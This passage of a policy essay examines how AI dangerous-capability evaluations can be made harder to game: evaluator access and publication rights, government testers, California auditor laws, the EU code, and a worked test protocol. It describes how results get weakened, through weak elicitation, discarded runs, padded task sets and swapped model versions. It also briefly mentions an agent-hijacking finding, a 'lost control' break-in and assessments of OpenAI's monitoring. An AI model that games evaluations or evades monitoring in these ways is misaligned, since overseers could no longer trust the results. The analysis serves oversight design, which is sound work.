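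These limits matter because employees know where the problems are. An engineer might tell an assessor that the team dropped a planned test, which none of the approved files would show. An assessor with a narrow scope can do excellent work and still miss the danger, as can a battery laboratory that receives only half-charged cells.

Still, the four assessments go well beyond earlier practice. When METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, they had six days on site and could not query the model involved. Mowshowitz's *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators* welcomes the new arrangements and OpenAI's choice of partners, but says the arrangements fall short of what OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged in September.

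### Who decides what the public learns?

Anthropic can't veto METR's findings, but it can require METR to remove information in narrow categories. METR may say publicly that it disagrees with a deletion, without revealing what Anthropic removed. Other evaluators have less freedom to publish. SecureBio, which is reviewing the chapter on chemical and biological weapons in Anthropic's August risk report, needs the company's approval to publish. Anthropic says it may give SecureBio more freedom after this review.

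OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential information, even if it is evidence for Apollo's conclusions, but it can't ask for a removal merely because a finding is unfavourable. Apollo can explain how the deletions affect its conclusions. It may publish something an employee told it only if OpenAI formally confirms the statement or Apollo can establish it independently.

This rule guards against rumours and misunderstandings, but it also lets OpenAI keep some inconvenient information out of the report by declining to confirm it. Apollo may then say that OpenAI declined, which is a useful protection because it tells readers that something is missing. In the disclosure models, companies could hide bad results largely because outsiders didn't know whether there was anything to hide.

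The evaluators had to negotiate for these rights. On October 5, 2026, both companies were still seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, two people familiar with the talks told Reuters for *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. Anthropic said this did not accurately describe all its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval rights over the full text of reports. The terms had been worse that summer, when METR and Redwood assessed OpenAI's monitoring. They gave the company a 61-page report and agreed to publish only a broad summary. They could not disclose what OpenAI had removed, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*.

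### Why developers hesitate

Companies have reason to limit what evaluators see because, as Charnock and colleagues explain, an embedded evaluator might discover misconduct that damages the company's reputation or exposes it to lawsuits. A court could also force an evaluator to hand over what it had learned. The legal risk is real. In the week OpenAI announced its four assessors, California sued the company over the Hugging Face break-in and what the state's attorney general called a pattern of lost control.

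In the cost model, an embedded evaluator raises both *d*, the chance that a test finds a danger, and *q*, the chance that a hidden danger is later traced to the company. Once the evaluator is embedded, the higher *q* makes honest testing more attractive. But a company that expects a test to find a danger can avoid both increases by not inviting an evaluator or by offering a narrow scope.

Trade secrets are another concern, because evaluators on site will see some sensitive information by accident. Companies can supervise evaluators, keep them away from unrelated work and make them wait before joining a competitor. The assessment also takes researchers' and engineers' time. Charnock and colleagues think companies can manage all these problems if they agree in advance on access, deletions and how to respond to court orders.

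They recommend continuous assessments and detailed public reports at least every three months. Evaluators would control the text and get any further information they requested unless the company gave a specific reason to refuse. These terms would make it harder for a company to time assessments to its advantage or avoid scrutiny by narrowing their scope, but they would still be voluntary.

### Government testers

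A government institute doesn't depend on a company for funding, and the company can't switch to a more lenient government. In August 2024, OpenAI and Anthropic agreed to give the US institute, now called the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), access to new models before and after release, as SC Media's *OpenAI, Anthropic to give model access to NIST's AI Safety Institute* reported. The UK's institute, AISI, has similar agreements.

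These testers have found real problems. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) reports that CAISI found two security flaws in ChatGPT agent, a model that can operate websites for its user. An attacker who combined them with a trick for hijacking the model could, about half the time, take control of the computers it was using. CAISI had early access to the system but did this testing on the released version, so its findings could lead to fixes but not delay the launch.

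The agreements are voluntary, so a government tester still depends on the company's goodwill for access to unreleased models. The European Commission has a stronger position because the EU's AI Act lets it test a model without the company's permission.

### California's rules for auditors

California passed two laws in September 2026 that regulate AI auditors. Under SB 813, the state will designate "independent verification organizations" with expertise in assessing AI risks. The law's text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), lets these organizations charge the companies they assess, as long as the fee is a reasonable market rate and does not depend on the result. This rules out a bonus for a favorable report, but a company that dislikes the result can still hire a different organization next time. A similar rule would not have removed the pressure that TÜV SÜD's engineer described.

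The other law, AB 1405, creates a public register of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law. From 2029, auditors must register before doing this work, although the governor has ordered the register to open in 2027. They may not audit their own work or have interests that would impair their independence, though reasonable pay for the audit doesn't count. They also may not negotiate for a job with a company while auditing it. An earlier draft, shown alongside the final text in CalMatters' *AB 1405* (2026), would have stopped them from taking such a job for 12 months after the audit.

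Neither law requires a developer to hire an auditor. Mondaq's *California Finalizes Next Wave Of State AI And Privacy Regulation* describes a separate California law that requires operators of companion chatbots to have independent child safety audits. SB 813 offers other developers a modest legal benefit for being audited. If someone sues over harm from an AI system, an audit of that system under the state's standards is relevant to the case but does not decide it.

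An auditor under AB 1405 gives its report to the company, which need not publish it unless another law requires it. A company could therefore keep a bad report private. But the auditor must keep its records for ten years, and an injured person's lawyers might be able to get them. Companies that expect a bad result thus have a reason not to order an audit.

AB 1405 does more about weak audits because it requires the report to list what the auditor did not assess and where it lacked access or evidence, so readers can see how narrow the audit was. Xinhua's *California enacts new AI auditing laws* (2026) reports that the software industry's trade association opposed both laws, arguing that California-specific rules would add to a patchwork while national and international standards were still developing. OpenAI supported both laws.

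### Could AI companies copy the Gujarat reform?

None of these arrangements assigns evaluators at random or pays them from a common fund. Random assignment would be harder in AI than it was in Gujarat, which had 34 audit firms in the second year of the experiment, because few organizations can assess the most capable models. An evaluator might also know a lot about biological weapons but little about computer security. But choosing at random among even three qualified evaluators would make it harder for a company to reward a lenient one, provided the company had to accept the choice. Running a common fund would take less expertise, and companies could pay into it according to their revenue or computing power.

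No one routinely repeats the evaluators' work, either. OpenAI's four assessors mostly study different questions, so they can do little to check one another. Repeat tests should be easier than in Gujarat in one respect, because a company can save an exact copy of a model and let a second evaluator run the same test on it, while a chimney's smoke changes from day to day. But rechecking one assessment in five would be a weak deterrent, because each evaluator carries out only a few. A regulator would probably need to recheck most of the important ones.

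Paying evaluators for accuracy would require a reliable way to tell who was right. That may be possible for a hacking test with a clear result, but not for a judgment about whether a model could secretly work against its developer. If evaluators disagreed about that, paying those closest to the majority might only discourage unusual findings.

Gujarat also had a regulator that could shut a plant down, so plants had a reason to pollute less once the audits became more honest. METR can publish a worrying report about Anthropic, but it can't order a pause. Charnock and colleagues want evaluators to take serious unresolved concerns to the company's board. If the company still doesn't act, they want evaluators to go to a government body as the practice matures.

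## How can test rules be written so that a weak test does not pay?

A weak test stops benefiting a company once passing it no longer frees the company from its obligations. Independent testers can help, but someone still has to decide what they test, how hard they try and which model the result covers. In AI, the most detailed rules on these points are in the safety chapter of the European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), the voluntary code that accompanies the EU's AI Act. Medical and food regulators have used some of the same ideas for longer, so their experience provides better evidence of how these ideas fail.

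### Putting the burden on the company

Under a rule-out standard, a company gains nothing by skipping a test, because without the test it has to apply the safeguards. Anthropic activated its ASL-3 protections on this principle. Similarly, under the EU code, a developer may continue to develop, release or use a model only after determining that its risks are acceptable.

As the battery example showed, though, a rule-out standard on its own mostly replaces skipped tests with weak ones. Suppose that 20% of models are dangerous and that tests never flag a harmless one. If a test detects only 10% of dangerous models, a clean result lowers the chance that a model is dangerous only to about 18%. To lower it to 2%, the test would have to detect about 92% of them. A regulator could therefore set a minimum detection rate for any test that lifts the safeguards. It could estimate that rate by secretly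 giving the testers a model known to have the dangerous ability, though this doesn't work for abilities no model has yet shown. The EU code sets no such minimum. It generally requires state-of-the-art methods, unless a less advanced one can "conclusively" rule out the risk.

The standard also burdens harmless products whenever tests can't show whether they are dangerous. Suppose, with invented numbers, that 20 of 100 models are dangerous. Tests reveal the danger in 12 of the 20 and are unclear about the other 8. They clear 50 of the 80 harmless models and are unclear about 30. If safeguards are required only after a positive result, 8 dangerous models go without them. Under a rule-out standard none do, but 38 more models need safeguards, and 30 of those are harmless. The extra safeguards are worthwhile if a dangerous model without them does at least 4.75 times as much harm as safeguards for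 one model cost. Filters on a chatbot might easily meet that condition, but a long halt to development might not, and a company facing a halt would also try much harder to have its model declared harmless.

A company can also rely on an old clean result, so the rules need to say when tests are due. The EU code requires a full assessment before release. During development, it requires lighter tests at trigger points based on, for example, time, training compute or the number of people with access. But each developer chooses its own trigger points, and the lighter tests don't have to meet the code's standards of rigour, even though their results help decide whether a full assessment follows early. A company could use a weak light test to put off the full one until just before launch, when a bad result is hardest to act on. If test dates depend only on the calendar, a company can also schedule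 a big upgrade for the week after a test. Requiring a test after six months or after a set increase in compute, whichever comes first, makes this harder.

### How hard must the testers try?

A minimum standard of elicitation makes it harder to narrow a test. Under the EU code, testers must at least match the skill of the people who might misuse the model, and must give the model the tools it is likely to have in real use. They should also get enough time (the code suggests at least 20 business days for most tests), enough computing power to repeat runs, and engineers to fix bugs and refusals that lower the score. Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Elicitation for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* (2025) compares what eight developers reported about their elicitation with this standard.

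The developer still writes the misuse scenario. If the developer assumes a lone amateur with a small budget, the testers can match that person's skill with little effort.

The test setup can change a score enough to reverse the conclusion. *STREAM (ChemBio)* (McCaslin, Alaga and colleagues, 2025) proposes a standard for reporting chemical and biological evaluations and illustrates it with an invented model. With the ordinary setup, the model scores 47.3%, well below the human experts' average of 62%. With better supporting software, more time and the best of five answers, it scores 63.7%. A company could truthfully report either that the model was worse than the experts or that it was slightly better, although the experts' average is uncertain because there were only 15 of them.

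It might be better for a rule to require testers to keep doubling the token budget until the score almost stops rising than to set a fixed minimum. A fixed minimum would soon be out of date, and companies would have no reason to exceed it. If the score is still rising when the money runs out, the test hasn't ruled out the danger.

### A margin that rewards effort

The EU code also requires a safety margin, which must account for weak elicitation, later improvements to the model and safeguards that fail. It doesn't specify how large the margin should be.

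A fixed safety margin does little to deter a company from deliberately narrowing its tests. Suppose the danger begins at a score of 60 and the company must stay below 50. If the company can lower its score by 15 points by testing with a small budget, it gains as much from doing so as it would without the margin.

The margin works better if it shrinks as the test gets stronger. For example, a model might have to score below 35 if the company tests it with a small budget, but only below 50 if the company uses a large one. A model that scores 40 with the small budget and 48 with the large one would then pass only the thorough test, so the company would have a reason to pay for it. But a model that scores 34 and 55 would pass only the weak test. To prevent this, the two limits have to differ by at least the biggest gain that extra effort produces on similar models.

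### Results with and without safeguards

A company that may choose which version to test can pick the one that refuses most requests, which can hide how much the model knows. In *Mind the Mitigation Gap*, Bowen, Dombrowski and colleagues (2025) tested four older models on questions about potentially dangerous chemistry, and then on the same questions rewritten as openly dangerous requests. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 both answered 70–75% of the questions correctly, but GPT-4o complied with half of the dangerous requests and o1 with fewer than 15%. Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro also complied with fewer than 15%, but it answered only about 45% of the questions correctly.

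A report would make o1 look as risky as GPT-4o if it covered only knowledge, and as safe as Gemini if it covered only refusals. But someone who got around the safeguards would gain much more from o1 than from Gemini. The researchers had no access to versions without safeguards, so they used questions mild enough for the models to answer.

*AI Companies Should Report Pre- and Post-Mitigation Safety Evaluations* links each combination of results to a different response. If a model has dangerous abilities but reliably refuses to use them, the company may be able to offer it through its own service but should not publish the weights. If the model has no dangerous abilities but refuses too few harmful requests, release may be safe, but the company needs better safeguards before its next model. The EU code now requires developers to compare the risk when safeguards are in place to the risk from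 the fully elicited model.

A company could still supply a poor version of its model for the test without safeguards. Meta described some of its cyber tests as "without guardrails", but the models kept refusing requests. Removing safeguards can also accidentally damage a model. McCaslin and colleagues point out that in two of OpenAI's tests of o1, the version with safeguards scored higher than the one without. A rule could address both problems by using the higher of the two scores.

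### Filing the plan before the test

Medical researchers have long been tempted to choose a measure of success after seeing the results. A trial that measures ten outcomes may well show an improvement in one by chance. Trial registration is meant to prevent such late choices by having researchers file their main outcome in a public database before the trial starts.

The main American registry for clinical trials, ClinicalTrials.gov, opened in 2000. Kaplan and Irvin (2015), in *Likelihood of Null Effects of Large NHLBI Clinical Trials Has Increased*, examined 55 large government-funded trials of drugs and supplements for heart disease. Before 2000, 17 of 30 trials (57%) reported a significant benefit, compared with 2 of 25 (8%) afterwards. Registration could have caused this fall by stopping researchers from picking favourable outcomes. But ordinary heart treatment also improved over this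 period, which made it harder for a new drug to show a benefit, so registration may explain only part of the fall.

Researchers have also found ways to weaken registration, and AI companies could copy most of them:

- They can file vague plans. *The Quality of Registration of Clinical Trials* found that only 57.6% of main outcomes in 2012 were specific and had a meaningful time frame where they needed one, though this was up from 38.2% a few years earlier.
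- They can change the plan later. According to *Funding source and primary outcome changes in clinical trials registered on ClinicalTrials.gov*, trials that changed their main outcome were more likely to report a significant result.
- They can publish something different. Talebi, Redberg and Ross (2020), in *Consistency of trial reporting between ClinicalTrials.gov and corresponding publications*, found at least one discrepancy between database and article in 74% of late-stage trials in leading journals, though not every discrepancy is serious.
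- They can avoid finishing. *Misreporting of Patient-Relevant and Study Design Elements in Anesthesiology Randomized Controlled Trials* cites earlier findings that 29.5% of trials had disclosed no results four years after completion, and that some researchers deliberately left finished trials marked as "ongoing".

Legal duties seem to increase the registration and reporting of clinical trials. American law requires researchers to register certain trials within 21 days of enrolling the first patient and to report results within a year of completion, according to *Registration and reporting of clinical trials affiliated with California universities*. *Registration, publication, and outcome reporting among pivotal clinical trials* found more registration and reporting of trials of high-risk heart devices after the law took effect, though it could not show that the law was the cause. Without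 a duty, compliance can be very poor. The law required researchers at thirty UK universities to report results for only a handful of their trials, and *Clinical trial reporting performance of thirty UK universities on ClinicalTrials.gov* found that only 1.6% of the universities' trials had results reported in line with the World Health Organization's best practice.

### When an unfiled test blocks approval

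The European Food Safety Authority (EFSA) has a stronger means of enforcement, because companies need its assessment before they can sell certain products. Since 2021, a company has had to notify EFSA of each supporting study before the study begins. According to the consultancy FoodChain ID, if the company notifies EFSA late or not at all without a good reason, its application is invalid, and EFSA will assess a new one only six months after the company has notified the studies. The company must submit the results even if they are unsatisfactory, according to another consultancy, CIRS Group. For pesticides, unexplained gaps in the data from a notified study can also suspend the assessment for six months, according to EFSA's *Process and responsibilities for study notification of pesticide dossiers* (2023). Laboratories in the EU must notify EFSA as well, so a company can't easily hide a study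 by not reporting it.

The rule has been hard on companies. The trade publication Meat-Milk reports that EFSA rejected 10 of the first 19 applications it checked for new kinds of food, all for notification problems, mostly late filing. Few of these companies seem to have been hiding a danger. NutraIngredients (2023) says that 71% of the tests at issue were of a food's composition or stability, and that companies had generally filed their animal and human safety studies correctly.

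A company could also exploit gaps in the rules. In feedback published by EFSA (2024), German officials said it was unclear whether a study starts when its director signs the plan, when someone audits the plan or when the experiment begins. CropLife Europe (2022), the pesticide industry's association, points out that the rules provide for late filing, for example when a company did not originally intend to use the study in the EU. An AI company could similarly say that a run with a bad result was never meant as a safety evaluation.

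McCaslin and colleagues want AI developers to state in advance which results would change their conclusion, and to file this statement publicly or with a credible outsider. In their sample text, a developer gives British and American government testers five warning signs, any three of which would move the model to a higher risk tier. For AI, private filing is better than a public database when the plan could help an attacker. But their standard covers only the quality of reporting, so a company could earn full marks by describing a weak test well.

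Filing is most useful if the company must then report every run, including those it abandoned. Otherwise it can repeat the test until it gets a clean result. The EU code requires "all results" that are relevant to understanding the risk, and at least five random samples of what the model did in each relevant test. The word "relevant" leaves the company some discretion. Automatic logs would help because the computers needed to run a large model record the work, although the company controls those records too.

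### Letting outsiders repeat and dispute the test

Unannounced repeat tests give a company a reason not to narrow its own test, as they did for the auditors in Gujarat. The EU code provides for something fairly close to this after a model is released. Developers must give enough independent evaluators free access to the model's most capable version and to the version with the fewest safeguards. Developers may not retaliate against evaluators who follow basic rules, and normally can't delay publication of the findings by more than 30 business days. But the developer sets the criteria for choosing these evaluators, and their findings come too late to affect the launch. A regulator that held a copy of the model could instead wait until the company had submitted its results, then choose which tests to repeat.

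An outsider can also weaken a company's case without running any tests. In *Declare and Justify*, Barnett and Thiergart (2024) propose that developers publish and defend the assumptions behind a clean result: that the testers considered every way the model could cause harm, that a model that fails the practice task would also fail the dangerous one, and that the tests brought out the model's full ability. A company that tested with a small budget would have to argue that no attacker would spend more, and an expert could show that this was wrong.

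Barnett and Thiergart propose halting development if the company cannot justify its assumptions. They also say many of these assumptions can't currently be justified, particularly for models that might cause harm on their own initiative. Their rule could therefore stop many harmless models. It would also bring back the pressure Karnofsky described at Anthropic, because reviewers would know that rejecting a single assumption meant a halt. Requiring a larger safety margin for each unjustified assumption would be a milder response, and reviewers might be more willing to use it.

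### Which model did the company test?

A clean test result means little if the company releases a different version of the model. McCaslin and colleagues ask developers to identify each tested version, say whether it is identical to the released one, and estimate the difference in ability if it isn't. The EU code defines "model" broadly for risk assessment, to include the most advanced versions, those with few or no safeguards, and those in wide use.

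The code also lists changes that may require a new assessment, including further training, new tools and more computing power per answer. If the company makes such a change deliberately and it undermines the case for release, the company must finish the assessment before offering the new version. This seems to cover an upgrade like Google's new Deep Think mode, but only if the change is "material", and the company is the first to judge whether it is.

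A numerical rule would leave less room to argue about what counts as a new model. Any version that gained more than, say, ten points on a fixed set of public benchmarks could count. The new Deep Think's jump on ARC-AGI-2 would easily have qualified. Companies would rarely hold these scores down, because they use them to advertise their models. The main weakness is that a model could become better at something dangerous without improving on the chosen benchmarks.

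The code reduces some duties for a model that is "similarly safe or safer" than an earlier one. Among other conditions, the new model must score no higher on light benchmarks, apart from negligible or minor increases. The earlier model must normally have had a full assessment, but a model on the market before the code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without it. The code doesn't clearly prevent a company from using each exempted model as the reference for the next, so small increases might add up. McCaslin and colleagues warn of a similar "ratcheting" effect when companies judge models only against other models. Comparing every new version with the last fully tested one would prevent this buildup.

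Someone outside the company could make these classifications, as California's DMV did for Tesla. The stricter classification should apply until the outsider decides, so that companies don't gain by delay. The outsider would need enough staff, because an overworked office might accept whatever classification the company proposes. In a statement reproduced in Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting of the EU code say that they wrote it for about 5 to 15 companies, but that the AI Act's compute threshold may soon cover hundreds of models. They want the Commission's AI safety unit to grow to 100 people.

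### Smaller steps and later penalties

These rules make avoidance harder, but a company will keep looking for ways around them if a positive result is expensive enough. Suppose a score of 60 triggers a duty that costs $100 million. A company whose model scores 62 can avoid that cost by lowering its score by three points. If the duty is instead split into four duties of $25 million each, triggered at 45, 55, 65 and 75, a small reduction saves at most $25 million.

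Steps are less effective against a very weak test. If the model's true score is 78 but a weak test gives 53, the company avoids three of the four duties and saves $75 million. Steps also create more thresholds, so a company whose model scores 46 gains a reason to lower the result slightly. Steps work best with rules that prevent large errors, such as a minimum standard of elicitation.

The EU code requires companies to define tiers of risk, including at least one that the model has not reached, and to estimate when a future model will exceed the highest tier reached so far. The forecast could matter as much as the tiers, because a company that knows roughly when to expect a positive result can prepare safeguards in advance and lose less time when it comes. This lowers *C* in the cost model without weakening the duty.

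A regulator can also penalize companies for dangers that a reasonable test would have found. In the battery example, the penalty would have to be $1 billion for the weak test to cost the company as much as the full one. If saved copies and repeat tests raised the chance of tracing the harm from 10% to 50%, $200 million would be enough. The penalty should apply only to a company that fell short of a standard it knew beforehand. Without that limit, companies that had tested properly would pay as much as those that hadn't, because almost any danger looks easy to find after an accident. Penalties also work poorly for disasters too large for the company ever to pay for.

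### A worked protocol

In an invented example, a regulator wants to know whether a new model is too good at hacking for general release. If the model can complete 60% of 100 practice tasks, the company must restrict the model's most advanced cyber abilities to approved users. With a safety margin of ten points, the company avoids this duty only if the model scores below 50%.

| Step | Rule | What the company could still do |
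|---|---|---|
| Filing | Four weeks before testing, the company files the tasks, the number of runs and the meaning of each result | Try the tasks privately and file a plan that it expects to pass |
| Fixing the version | The company deposits an exact copy of the model with the regulator | Deposit an early version and improve it later |
| Elicitation | Testers use a version that rarely refuses, and double the token budget until the score rises by less than two points | Assign inexperienced staff or supply a damaged version |
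| Running the test | The testers do ten runs at each budget and report all of them | Blame high scores on software faults |
| Repeat test | The regulator picks a third of all filed tests at random for an outsider to repeat | Delay access or press for a lenient tester |
| Decision | An outside panel decides within two weeks, and the restriction applies until then | Dispute the result, or use the model internally in the meantime |
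| After release | The company retests after six months or a material change | Split an upgrade into small changes |

The choice of tasks at the filing stage can decide the outcome. A model that can solve 52 of the 100 tasks is over the limit, but if the company adds 25 tasks that no model can solve, the score falls to 52 out of 125, or about 42%, and the model passes. The regulator could prevent this by choosing the tasks itself or by requiring proof that a human expert has solved each one. It could also make private practice less useful by holding back some tasks until the company has deposited the model.

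During elicitation, the score might be 31% with 5 million tokens per task, 39% with 10 million, 46% with 20 million, 51% with 40 million and 52% with 80 million. If the company could stop at 20 million, it would pass. Under the doubling rule, it has to continue to 80 million, when the score rises by only one point. The company could still keep the scores low by giving the model poor tools, because more tokens would then make little difference. A repeat test should therefore use the outsider's own setup as well as the company's.

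Discarding runs could also change the result. Suppose the ten runs at the largest budget average 52%, and the three best score 58% each. If the company discards those three because of a supposed software fault, the remaining seven average about 49% and the model passes. Sometimes the fault is real, for instance when the model has found a shortcut that has nothing to do with hacking. The company should therefore report both averages and give the records of the discarded runs to the outside panel, which should decide which average counts.

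If restricting the release would cost the company $25 million, and a repeat test would always expose a manipulated result, any penalty above $75 million makes manipulation unprofitable on average. If the repeat test would expose it only half the time, the penalty has to exceed $150 million.

The company's last opportunities to get around the rules come when the panel makes its decision and after release. A restriction on outside users matters little to a company that mainly wants the model for its own research, so the panel's decision has to cover internal use as well. After release, the company could make five upgrades that each add three points and call none of them material. If the rule compares each version with the deposited copy, a ten-point limit would require a new test at the fourth upgrade, when the total gain reaches twelve points.
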